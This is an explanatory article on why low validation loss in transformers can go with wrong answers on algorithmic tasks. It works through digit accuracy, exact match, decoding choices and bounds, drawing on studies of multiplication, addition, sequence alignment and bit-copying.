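# Why low validation loss can go with wrong answers on algorithmic tasks: digit accuracy and exact match

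## What do validation loss, digit accuracy and exact match measure?

An algorithmic task is a problem with a fixed procedure that leads to one right answer, such as multiplying two whole numbers, sorting a list or filling in a table by a rule. Researchers often train neural networks on such tasks because a computer can generate as many examples as they need and check every answer. They usually follow a model's progress through its validation loss, which is an average over single symbols in examples kept out of training. People who need the answers care about how often the whole answer is right, which can be a very different number. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to multiply four-digit numbers, and it settled at about 81% of digits correct and about 1% of products correct.

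### From a product to a string of tokens

The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In most arithmetic experiments, a token is a single character. One sample problem from Bai and colleagues' data is 8331 × 5015 = 41779965. They write every number with its lowest digit first, so the model receives `1338*5105`, followed by a few delimiter symbols, and has to continue with `56997714`, which is eight tokens, one for each digit of the answer.

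The reversed order follows the way people multiply on paper. The units digit of a product depends only on the two units digits of the operands, while higher digits also depend on carries, the amounts passed up from lower columns. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained models on both orders. The sum 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 ends in 1740 in their plain format and in 0471 in their reverse format. (The order in which a model learns the digits is another matter, and need not follow the order of writing.)

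Tokens can also hold several digits, as they do in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) objects that the token boundaries in these models are arbitrary. The number 41779965 becomes 417, 799 and 65 when its digits are grouped in threes from the left, and 41, 779 and 965 when they are grouped from the right. Either way the answer has three tokens, so its average loss per token is not comparable with an average over eight single-digit tokens, and the share of correct tokens is no longer the share of correct digits. All the figures below assume one token per digit.

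### How a model is scored and how it answers

At each position the transformer computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss at that position is then −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Certainty about the correct digit costs 0 nats, a probability of one half costs 0.693, and an even guess among ten digits costs ln 10, about 2.303. For T tokens the loss is the average

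L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T],

and the validation loss is this average on held-out examples.

Validation loss depends on which tokens are included in the average. The training objective in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) covers only the response. An average that also included the operands would contain eight random digits, each with a loss of roughly 2.3 nats, however well the model multiplied.

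When the program computes the loss, it gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even where the model would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this teacher forcing in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. So the loss on the fifth digit of a product measures how well the model predicts that digit given the four correct digits before it.

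Suppose a hypothetical model has nearly learned the sample problem. It gives probability 0.99 to the correct digit at seven of the eight places. At the ten-thousands place, it gives 0.45 to the digit 6 and 0.40 to the correct digit, 7. The loss is 0.010 nats at each of the seven places and 0.916 nats at the ten-thousands place. The total over all eight digits, called the answer loss, is 0.987 nats, or 0.123 per token.

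When the model answers by itself, it predicts each token from the problem and its own earlier tokens, not from the correct digits. Under greedy decoding it writes the most probable token, so this model always writes a 6 at the ten-thousands place and gets the product wrong. If the remaining digits come out as before, its answer is 41769965. Under sampling, the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The same model, with the same loss, would then produce the correct product in about 37% of attempts (0.99⁷ × 0.40, which equals the exponential of minus the answer loss).

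Many programs also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 favour the likelier tokens. At 0.8, the chance of the correct 7 rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 (if the other eight digits share the leftover probability equally), and the chance of the wrong 6 rises from 0.45 to about 0.50. Zhao and colleagues sample at 0.8 by default, and they repeated their addition experiments with greedy decoding to check that the main pattern did not depend on this choice. Jurafsky and Martin warn that greedy decoding makes ordinary prose generic and repetitive, but this is not a problem when the task is to multiply numbers.

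Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that people too often conflate teacher forcing, used in training, with free generation, used in deployment. Under greedy decoding, both modes give the same exact match result. If the most probable token is correct at every position under teacher forcing, the model sees the same contexts when it generates freely and writes the same tokens. If it is wrong at any position, the answer is wrong in both modes. Digit accuracy can differ between the modes, because after writing a wrong digit, the model computes the next one from a context that teacher forcing would not have given it, and the later digits may get better or worse.

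### Five answers to one problem

Exact match scores an answer 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise, and over a test set it is the share of problems that score 1. Digit accuracy is the share of digits that are right. Edit distance, as Jurafsky's Stanford lecture slides define it, is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The slides also list a variant that counts a substitution as 2, but the counts below treat every edit as 1. A fourth measure is how far the answer's value is from the correct value, regardless of which digits match.

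The answer 41769965 has seven of eight digits right and an edit distance of 1 from the correct product. Its value is off by 10,000, or 0.024%, but its exact match score is 0. The table compares it with the correct product and three other wrong answers, with digits lined up from the units place.

| Answer to 8331 × 5015 | Digits right | Edit distance | Error in value | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
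| 41779965 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 41769965 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.024% | 0 |
| 31779965 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 23.9% | 0 |
| 4177996 | 2 of 8 | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 141779965 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 239% | 0 |

The last two rows look odd, and they come from the bookkeeping. To compare digits at all, one has to decide which digit of the answer stands against which digit of the truth, and what to do when the lengths differ. Zhao and colleagues spell out their rule. They find the length W of the longest correct answer in the test set, which is 4 for their sums. They turn reversed outputs back into ordinary order, cut each prediction down to its rightmost W characters, and fill up short numbers with zeros on the left. The digit-wise error at place i is then the fraction of test problems in which the i-th digit from the right differs from the true one:

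E_i = (number of problems with a wrong digit at place i) / N,

where N is the number of problems, i = 0 is the units place and i = 1 the tens.

With W = 8, this rule drops the extra leading 1 from 141779965 and counts every digit as correct, though the answer is more than three times too large. The answer 4177996 is missing only its last digit, but that shifts the other digits one place to the right, so only two match, by chance. The rule is sensible for tracking each place separately during training, but it means that even 100% digit accuracy doesn't prove the answers are right.

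Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, measure length separately. In their benchmark of numerical tasks, they treat exact match as the "golden standard" and add two scores, digit match and dlength, the difference in length. In their example, a model wrote 425.925535321 when the correct answer was 31415.92653582. Whole-number parts are aligned from the units digit and decimals from the decimal point, and missing digits count as errors. Two of the five whole-number digits and six of the eight decimals match, so digit match is 8/13, or 0.62. The whole-number part is two digits too short and the decimal part one digit too long, so dlength is 3. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the same three scores, again with exact match as the primary one.

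### Answers longer than a number

Nothing in the definition of exact match requires the answer to be a number. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, train small transformers to fill in a whole table. The task comes from biology, where the Needleman-Wunsch algorithm scores the best way to line up two genetic sequences. The model reads two strings of five letters each, drawn from A, C, G and T, and writes out a 6 × 6 table M row by row as one sequence. The top row and left column are always 0, −5, −10, −15, −20, −25. Every other entry follows from three neighbours:

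M(i, j) = max{ M(i−1, j−1) + s, M(i−1, j) − 5, M(i, j−1) − 5 },

where s is 5 if the i-th letter of the first string equals the j-th letter of the second, and −4 if it does not.

Suppose the first string begins with A and the second with AC. The first interior entry is max{0 + 5, −5 − 5, −5 − 5} = 5, and the entry to its right is max{−5 − 4, −10 − 5, 5 − 5} = 0. If the model mistakes the matching letters for a mismatch and writes −4 in the first cell, it gets −9 in the second cell instead of 0, even if it applies the rule correctly from then on. The error can then spread further through the table.

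So and colleagues count an answer, a table of 36 entries, as correct only if every entry is right. A table with one wrong entry has an exact match of 0 but a cell accuracy, the share of entries that are right, of 97%. Low cell accuracies also overstate what a model can do, since 11 of the 36 entries are the same in every problem and a model can get 31% without using the letters. They use cell accuracy only for diagnosis. In a companion experiment, the model writes eight successive rows of a cellular automaton, a line of 20 binary cells that all change by one fixed rule. An answer there is correct only if all 160 cells and the formatting tokens are right.

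### When a near miss is worth something

This strictness suits the task because each problem has one correct product, a machine can easily check it, and the point of having an algorithm is that its output needs no correction. An answer of 41769965 for the product of 8331 and 5015 is wrong, whereas a translation can differ from the reference and still be good.

The other reason is that answers feed into further steps. Calculating the sample product involves adding 41655 and 83310 to get a running sum of 124965, and later adding 41655000. If one digit of the running sum is wrong, such as 114965 for 124965, the final product is 41769965 instead of 41779965, even if every later step is correct. Some later steps also turn close numbers into very different results. The two products are within 0.024% of each other, but on division by 7 the correct one leaves a remainder of 3 and the wrong one leaves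 6.

When the number is an estimate, the measure should reward closeness. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) scores sorting and comparison by exact match, but scores addition, multiplication and division by a graded measure based on percentage error. Ordinary cross-entropy ignores how close a wrong digit is. If the correct 7 has probability 0.40, the loss is 0.916 nats whether the rest of the probability is on 6 or on 1. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* describes Number Token Loss, which replaces cross-entropy on numbers with an objective that treats them as continuous values. xVal goes further and encodes each number as a single continuous quantity. This loses the exact digits and so, according to the same paper, is unsuitable for exact arithmetic.

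Partial scores also help identify the kind of error a model makes, whereas exact match records only that the answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on adding longer and longer integers without tools or written working. Its answers kept roughly the right length while digit match fell sharply, so the errors were in the digits. When models had to pick the larger of two long decimals, dlength grew to between 30 and 60 and digit match stayed near 60%, which the researchers attributed mostly to missing digits.

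Zhao and colleagues looked at the differences between the true sums of four numbers and their models' answers. Early in training, at 1,000 to 1,800 steps, they needed a range of −800 to 800 to plot these errors. By 60,000 steps, −20 to 20 was enough. The errors followed a bell curve around zero that narrowed during training, even while the lower digits were still often wrong. Exact match would show little of this improvement. But a model could improve in this way by approximating sums more closely, without ever learning to add.

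## How can a low average loss go with wrong answers?

Validation loss is an average over the tokens of each answer and over problems, and both averages hide information that exact match depends on. Averaging over tokens hides how small losses add up over a long answer. Averaging over problems hides whether the loss is concentrated in a few problems or spread across all of them. Greedy decoding adds a further complication because it depends only on which token is most probable, not on how probable it is.

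### From token losses to a whole answer

Let x be a problem and y₁, …, y_n the n digits of its correct answer. By the chain rule of probability,

P(y₁ … y_n | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_n | x, y₁, …, y_(n−1)).

The factors on the right are the probabilities p₁, …, p_n that the program reads off under teacher forcing. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with an answer loss A = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_n) and an average loss L = A/n,

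P(whole correct answer) = exp(−A) = exp(−nL).

The probability a model assigns to a whole correct answer is e^(−nL), where n is the number of digits and L is the average loss per digit in nats. This is exact even when the digits depend on each other, because each digit's probability is already conditional on the correct digits before it. At a loss of 0.01 nats per digit, the probability is 92% for an 8-digit answer and 37% for a 100-digit answer.

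If we assume that each digit is right with the same probability q, independently of the others, then exact match for an n-digit answer is qⁿ. With q = 0.99, that is 92% for 8 digits, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. Some researchers use this formula to explain why exact match seems to jump as models grow. But real errors need not be independent. The multiplication model of Bai and colleagues got 81% of digits right, for which the formula gives 0.81⁸, or about 19%, but only about 1% of its products were correct.

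### One loss, three scores

Three hypothetical models write eight-digit answers, and all have the same validation loss of 0.288 nats per digit. Their mean loss per answer is therefore 2.30 nats, or ln 10.

One model gives the correct digit a probability of 1 at seven places in every answer. It has not learned the digit at the remaining place, where it gives each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. Greedy decoding still outputs a digit there, and that digit is correct in about a tenth of problems.

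Another model answers nine tenths of the problems correctly and with certainty. All its loss comes from the remaining tenth, the hard problems, at about 23 nats each. A problem has this loss when the model gives the correct digit a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at a single place and is almost sure of a different digit.

The last model gives every correct digit a probability of 0.75. Since no other digit can have more than 0.25, greedy decoding gets every answer right.

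| Model | Digit accuracy, greedy | Exact match, greedy | Exact match, one sample | Solved within 44 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned digit | 89% | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Hard problems | 99% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.75 everywhere | 100% | 100% | 10% | 99% |

Under sampling, the 0.75 model answers correctly 0.75⁸ of the time, or 10%. The unlearned-digit model also gets 10%. No model with the same average loss can do worse. The probability of sampling the correct answer to a problem is exp(−A), where A is the answer loss. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over problems is at least exp(−mean A), which is 10% here. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) derives the same bound for classifiers in general. A model's accuracy equals the bound when all problems have the same answer loss and exceeds it when the loss varies between problems, as it does for the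 hard-problem model.

The last column applies to a user who can sample many answers and has a program to pick out a correct one. Two of the models give the right answer a 10% chance on every problem, so 44 attempts are enough to solve 99% of them. Repeated attempts don't help the hard-problem model, because a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of a right answer is too small.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) build a theory on this difference. Their "coverage profile" measures how often a model assigns a response less than 1/N of its probability in the training data. When each problem has one right answer, this is the share of problems with an answer loss of at least ln N. The coverage profile therefore describes the tail of the distribution of answer losses, rather than its mean. They prove that good coverage is what best-of-N sampling needs to succeed.

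They also built a task in which a small transformer had to find paths through graphs. In 90% of the graphs, the training path followed one rule at each fork, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. A feature of the graph determined which rule applied, but it was too hard for the model to learn. The divergence between the model and the data kept falling during fine-tuning, but coverage was best around the middle of the run and then got worse as the model moved probability towards the common rule.

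In a simplified version, the model picks the common rule with probability r. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the mean answer loss from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, but it also lowers the share of problems solved within ten samples from 99.9% to 96.5%. Greedy exact match stays at 90% for any r above 0.5.

Someone has built a more extreme case than the 0.75 model for PARITY, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves that, for transformers with ordinary soft attention, the cross-entropy on this task goes to chance level as the strings get longer. The paper has no matching result for accuracy, because proving limits that strong would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

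Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, then showed that accuracy can still be perfect. They set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that its output score has the correct sign for every string. For an even number of positions n, the size of the score is 2 tanh(c)/n² for a positive constant c. At n = 100, this gives the right answer a probability of no more than 0.50005. When they tested the transformer on strings of up to 1,000 bits, it made no mistakes, but its loss approached 1 bit (0.693 nats), the same as a coin toss. Adding layer normalization, a rescaling step, let them bring the loss as close to zero as they liked without changing any answers.

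Rounding inside the network can also greatly reduce accuracy. Transformer Programs are transformers trained with soft internal decisions, which researchers later make discrete to extract a readable program. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026), an intermediate checkpoint for addition had 90.5% sequence accuracy (the paper's name for exact match) with soft decisions, but the program extracted from it got 14.2% of answers exactly right.

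### Where the errors fall

Digit accuracy alone confines exact match to a range, whatever the pattern of errors. Let E be the share of answers that are wrong. Each of them has at least one wrong digit and at most n, so the share of wrong digits, 1 − q, lies between E/n and E. Rearranging gives

1 − n(1 − q) ≤ exact match ≤ q.

Exact match is lowest when every wrong answer has exactly one wrong digit, and highest when wrong answers have no correct digits. With q = 0.99, the range is 92% to 99% for 8 digits, 80% to 99% for 20, and 0% to 99% for 100. The formula qⁿ gives 92.3% for 8 digits and 81.8% for 20, both close to the minimum because rare, independent errors seldom occur in the same answer.

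Uneven errors can raise or lower exact match, depending on how they are uneven. Suppose first that some places are harder than others, with accuracies q₁, …, q_n, but errors at different places are still independent. Exact match is then the product q₁ × … × q_n. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this is at most qⁿ, where q is now the average of the q_i, with equality only if all places are equally accurate. With eight digits and 95% digit accuracy, evenly spread errors give an exact match of 66%. If seven places are always right and one is right 60% of the time, digit accuracy is still 95%, but exact match is 60%.

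If some problems are harder than others, but all digits within a problem have the same accuracy q, then the average of qⁿ over problems is at least the nth power of the average q, again by Jensen's inequality. If half of the problems have a digit accuracy of 100% and half have 90%, the average is 95% as before, but exact match is 72%. In the extreme case, where 5% of answers have every digit wrong and the rest are perfect, exact match is 95%.

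A wrong digit doesn't lower exact match if the answer already contains another error. A model that fails on one class of problems gets only that class wrong, but a model that fails at one digit position gets some answers wrong in nearly every class. Very high digit accuracy is therefore poor evidence that answers are correct unless it is broken down by position and by problem. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, the models for addition and for ranking symbols by frequency had token accuracies of roughly 75% to 92% but sequence accuracies of roughly 3% to 40%.

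Chen and colleagues measured what happens to the loss when the difficulty is concentrated in a few problems. In another version of their path task, 94% of the graphs had a single valid path and were easy to learn. The remaining 6% had forks, and in most of these the right branch depended on a rule too hard to learn from the available examples. The researchers varied the path length from 8 intermediate layers to 24. The divergence summed over the whole path grew in proportion to the length, because longer paths gave each hard graph more forks to get wrong. Coverage did not change with length, because the share of hard graphs stayed the same.

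### When a low loss does guarantee the answer

A low enough loss does rule out wrong answers. If the answer loss on a problem is below ln 2, about 0.693 nats, the model gives the whole correct answer a probability above one half. This probability is the product of the digits' probabilities, none of which can be smaller than the product, so each correct digit also has a probability above one half, given the correct digits before it. The correct digit is therefore the most probable one at every step, and greedy decoding writes the correct answer.

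It follows that every problem the model gets wrong under greedy decoding contributes at least ln 2 to the total answer loss. If a share E of the answers is wrong, the mean answer loss is at least E × ln 2, and therefore

E ≤ (mean answer loss) / ln 2 = nL / ln 2.

For 8-digit answers, a loss of 0.001 nats per digit gives a mean answer loss of 0.008 nats. At most 1.2% of the answers can then be wrong, so exact match is at least 98.8%. A loss of 0.05 nats per digit, which many people would call low, gives a mean answer loss of 0.4 nats. Up to 57.7% of the answers can then be wrong, so exact match is only guaranteed to be at least 42.3%.

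The bound can't be improved without more information. Suppose that on 57.7% of problems a model splits its probability almost evenly between two digits at one place, with very slightly more on the wrong one, and that it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 everywhere else. Its loss is 0.05 nats per digit and its exact match is 42.3%. Another model with the same loss gives every correct digit a probability of 0.951 and gets every answer right.

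The bound gives no guarantee when the average loss is above ln 2/n nats per digit. That limit is 0.087 for 8 digits, 0.035 for 20 and 0.007 for 100, so the same loss can imply near-perfect answers on short problems but very little about answers on long ones.

The ln 2 argument relies on each problem having only one right answer. In *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) prove a bound for classification in general, where the correct label may be uncertain. If the family of models includes a perfect one and the cross-entropy is within ε of the best possible, the excess error rate is at most √(2ε). If we treat each possible answer as a class, this bound is about 13% for ε = 0.008, compared with 1.2% from the ln 2 argument. The general bound is looser because, when labels are noisy, a model can pick the second-best label with hardly any increase in loss.

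The general result of Chen and colleagues bounds the share of cases with a probability ratio of at least N by the divergence divided by ln N − 1 + 1/N. When a task has one right answer, the divisor can be ln N. In both versions, the number being divided is the loss of the whole sequence, which can be large for a long sequence even when the loss per token is small.

A result from imitation learning also supports summing the loss over each sequence. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a learner that copies an expert's sequences of actions by minimizing this summed logarithmic loss. The paper bounds the distance between the learner's whole sequences and the expert's. When the expert is deterministic, as a multiplication algorithm is, the bound shrinks as the number of training sequences grows and does not depend explicitly on their length.

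The threshold of one half matters because greedy decoding can miss the correct answer even when it is the most probable sequence. In an example with four tokens from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and produces a sequence with probability 0.048. Taking the second most probable token at the second step allows a more probable token at the third step, and the resulting sequence has probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054.

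The best output also depends on the metric. Suppose a model writes the highest digit first and, because a carry is uncertain, assigns a probability of 0.40 to the answer 200, 0.35 to 199 and 0.25 to 189. Writing 200 maximizes expected exact match. Greedy decoding instead starts with 1, which has a total probability of 0.60, and produces 199. Choosing the likeliest digit at each place separately maximizes expected digit accuracy but gives 109, an answer to which the model assigns zero probability.

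Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, treat digit errors and whole-answer errors as the two ends of a family of losses that count wrong stretches of N tokens. When N = 1, the loss counts wrong tokens, and when N is the length of the sequence, it counts wrong sequences. They prove that no polynomial-time decoding method is optimal for every probability distribution, even if the model's next-token probabilities are exactly right. This problem does not arise in arithmetic if the model has learned the right probabilities, because all of the probability is then on one answer, but it can arise with a half-trained model.

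### Tokens that dilute the average

These figures all assume that the average covers only the answer digits. If it also covers the eight random operand digits, even a perfect multiplier has an average loss of 8 × 2.303 / 16 = 1.151 nats. If the model is at chance on one answer digit, the average rises to 9 × 2.303 / 16 = 1.295 nats.

A model with an average loss of 1.295 has an exact match of 10%, while a perfect model has a loss of 1.151 and an exact match of 100%. The two losses look close on a plot because they differ by only a ninth of the larger one. When the loss is computed on the answer digits alone, the same two models have losses of 0.288 and 0.

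Predictable tokens lower the average loss. If the program averages over the eight answer digits and eight delimiters or padding symbols that the model always gets right, the loss falls from 0.288 to 0.144 and token accuracy rises from 89% to 94%. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* therefore specifies a mask for each task that sets which positions count and how padding is treated.

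The same problem occurs in ordinary text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model's loss on short texts predicts its performance on short tasks well, but that several groups found a much weaker relation for long inputs. Most tokens in a long document can be predicted from the few words before them, even if the model has retained nothing from earlier pages. Fang and colleagues responded with LongPPL, which computes the loss only on tokens that depend on the long context, and found that it tracks performance on long tasks.

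### A theorem about long answers

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) formalize dilution by length in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They prove that a transformer can get an answer wrong while its average loss on that answer is arbitrarily close to zero. Perplexity is exp(L), the exponential of the average loss, so it ranks models in the same order as the loss. In their task, the model receives a string of bits and a stop symbol, such as `01010|`, and has to copy the string.

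The theorem assumes that a model correctly copies the first N bits of some infinite bit string α for every N, always giving the correct next bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half. Then, for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is another N-bit string β that the model fails to copy under greedy decoding, even though its average loss on β is below −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model copies α with complete certainty, the average loss on the failed copies goes to zero as N grows.

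The proof relies on a continuity theorem by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For a large class of transformers, changing a small enough fraction of the prompt changes the next-token probabilities only slightly, as long as the last token stays the same. The fraction depends on the model but not on prompt length.

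Veličković and colleagues let β be α with one bit flipped. One bit is a tiny fraction of a long prompt, so the model's next-bit probabilities are almost the same when the prompt is β as when it is α. At each step, the next bit of α still has a probability above one half, so the model writes α instead of β and gets exactly one bit wrong.

The loss on that bit may be large, but it is limited because programs keep probabilities from reaching zero. If the floor is 10⁻¹⁰, the wrong bit adds at most 23 nats to the total. This raises the average by 0.023 nats over 1,000 bits and by 0.0002 over 100,000 bits. The answer loss does not shrink in this way, because the guarantee for greedy decoding requires it to stay above ln 2 for every string the model fails to copy. A researcher who looked at sums would therefore still see the failure.

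The theorem's loss differs from ordinary validation loss because Veličković and colleagues compute it with the model's own earlier outputs as context, whereas teacher forcing would supply the correct ones. This makes no difference if the flipped bit is the last, since the two contexts are then identical at every step. Their experiments use this case. The string α is all zeros, and β is all zeros except for a 1 at the end.

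They tested a small transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model from 2025, which they prompted to copy. As the strings got longer, the output probabilities for α and β became more similar, and so did the average losses. But the probability of copying α mostly stayed high, while the probability of copying β collapsed. The Gemma results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

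The theorem covers most common ways of giving a transformer information about position, including the sinusoidal and rotary encodings, because these are "compact", meaning their values stay within fixed limits however long the input is. Pasten and colleagues list exceptions, including some models that multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length and some theoretical constructions that use layer normalization without the usual small constant in the denominator. Chiang and Cholak used this kind of layer normalization to get their PARITY loss close to zero. It is not known whether the theorem extends to models that write out more intermediate steps as the input grows.

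The larger restriction is that the theorem only shows that failures exist beyond some length N. It doesn't give N for any real model or estimate how common the failures are. It doesn't apply to eight-digit products, where one digit is a large fraction of the answer and a mistake clearly raises the loss.

Pasten and colleagues have evidence that insensitivity to small changes appears at practical lengths. They gave several language models a row of 190 zeros and changed one symbol at random. In 100 trials per model, the change never altered the next token. In a more useful task, they asked the models whether a short Python function would compile, then broke the function by replacing a single token. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model from 2024, changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Microsoft's phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Both experiments test a single output token, so they support the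 continuity step but not the claim about averages. That claim follows from simple arithmetic once a long answer has only one wrong bit.

### Confidence against accuracy

Long answers are not the only place where the loss misleads. Veličković and colleagues also analyse a single yes-or-no decision, where there is nothing to average over within an answer. They assume that the model always gives its chosen option the same probability, 1 − γ, and is right in a share a of cases. Its loss is

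L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

Setting this loss equal for two models gives an "iso-perplexity curve", which shows how accurate a more confident model has to be to match the loss of a less confident one. A model that guesses at random, with a = 0.5, and gives its choices a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.714 nats. A model that gives its choices a probability of 0.9 has to be 72.3% accurate to match that. At 70% accuracy its loss is 0.765, so selecting by loss would favor the model that guesses at random.

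Loss can also fall while accuracy falls. A model with 95% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.531 nats. If its confidence rose to 0.9, its accuracy could drop to 81% before the loss returned to 0.531. As confidence approaches 1, the accuracy needed to keep the loss at that level also approaches 1, because even rare errors then add a lot to the average loss.

Real models are not equally confident in every decision, and Veličković and colleagues point out that for many observed pairs of loss and accuracy, no γ fits the formula. So they checked how often the ordering goes wrong in practice. They trained a transformer for 5,000 steps on parity with strings of up to 16 bits, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and compared each checkpoint's loss with its micro-F1 score, a measure of accuracy.

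On new strings of the lengths seen in training, the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94, so lower loss almost always went with better answers. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate checkpoint on these long strings had one of the highest losses and was among the most confident. This was one small model on one task, parity, chosen because it is hard for transformers to extend to longer inputs. But the answer to a parity problem is a single bit, so errors over many digits can't explain the reversal.

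## Which digits does training leave wrong, and why?

A transformer that stops improving on multiplication usually gets both ends of the product right and the middle wrong. The middle digits depend on the most digit products and the largest carries, and a model that has to write the answer straight away has no obvious place to keep the intermediate sums. Researchers disagree about whether the difficulty comes from multiplication itself or from how they present it to the model. On addition tasks, by contrast, some models learn the units digit last.

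### The model that stopped at 81%

Bai and colleagues trained their model from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. It had two layers and four attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. After 13 passes through the data, it levelled off at about 81% digit accuracy and 1% exact match, and its scores were the same after 60 passes. Exact match was also about 1% on the training problems, so the model had not memorized their answers. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better, with 80% digit accuracy and 1% exact match.

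To see which digits are hard, number the places from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits of the two factors and c₀ is the units digit of the product. Let r_k be the carry into place k, with r₀ = 0. Then

t_k = r_k + (the sum of a_i × b_j over all pairs with i + j = k),

c_k = t_k mod 10,

r_(k+1) = ⌊t_k / 10⌋.

The running sum t_k contains everything needed at place k. Its last digit is the digit to write, and the rest is the carry into the next place. For 8331 × 5015, the calculation goes like this:

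| Place | Digit products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₀ | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| c₁ | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| c₂ | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| c₃ | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| c₄ | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| c₅ | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| c₆ | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| c₇ | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The units digit takes one multiplication. The digit c₃ takes four, plus a carry that depends on six more. Carries in multiplication can also be much larger than 1. In 9999 × 9999, the carry into c₄ is 35. The top digit formally depends on all sixteen digit products, but the rough size of the answer is usually enough to determine it. Here 8,300 × 5,000 is 41.5 million, so the first digit is 4.

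Bai and colleagues plotted the loss for each digit separately. The losses on c₀, c₁ and c₇ fell first, while those on the middle digits, c₃ to c₆, never came down. The 12-layer model showed a similar pattern. The average loss can't have been very low, because by the ln 2 bound, a model that gets 99% of its answers wrong must have a loss of at least 0.086 nats per digit. But the average alone would not have shown that half of the digits were close to solved and the other half were stuck.

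The formula qⁿ gives an exact match of 18.5% for this model, but the reported figure is 1%. Uneven accuracy across positions explains only part of the gap. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and c₇ are always right, the other four digits must average 62%. If those four are equally accurate and errors are independent, exact match is 15%. In the most uneven case, six digits are perfect, one is right 10% of the time (the minimum for a model that always writes the most common digit) and one is right 38% of the time. Exact match is then 3.8%, still assuming independent errors.

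The errors in this model can't have been independent, however they were distributed over the positions. There were about 1.5 wrong digits per answer on average, and they must have been spread so evenly that almost every answer had at least one. Alternatively, the 81% may include symbols other than the eight digits, which would overstate digit accuracy. Bai and colleagues do not tabulate accuracy by position, so their figures don't show which explanation is correct.

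### Accuracy place by place

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a single-layer transformer's accuracy at each of the ten places of the answer when multiplying two five-digit numbers. They varied the form of the second factor, writing d for a random digit, so d000d covers numbers such as 70003.

| Accuracy (%) at | 0000d | d000d | ddddd |
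|---|---|---|---|
| c₉ | 100 | 98.6 | 91.3 |
| c₈ | 100 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| c₇ | 100 | 95.2 | 13.4 |
| c₆ | 100 | 85.1 | 10.5 |
| c₅ | 98.4 | 40.2 | 9.9 |
| c₄ | 95.4 | 28.6 | 9.5 |
| c₃ | 94.4 | 96.0 | 10.5 |
| c₂ | 94.9 | 96.4 | 12.3 |
| c₁ | 99.6 | 99.5 | 32.6 |
| c₀ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole product (exact match) | 85.3 | 16.8 | 0 |

When the second factor has five random digits, accuracy is above 90% at both ends of the product and at chance for most of the digits in between. In the d000d column, the second factor is a number like 70003. Multiplying a five-digit number by 70003 means adding two partial products, one that fills places c₀ to c₅ and one that fills c₄ to c₉. They overlap only at c₄ and c₅, the two places where accuracy drops sharply. The model could evidently multiply by a single digit but failed where it had to add the results.

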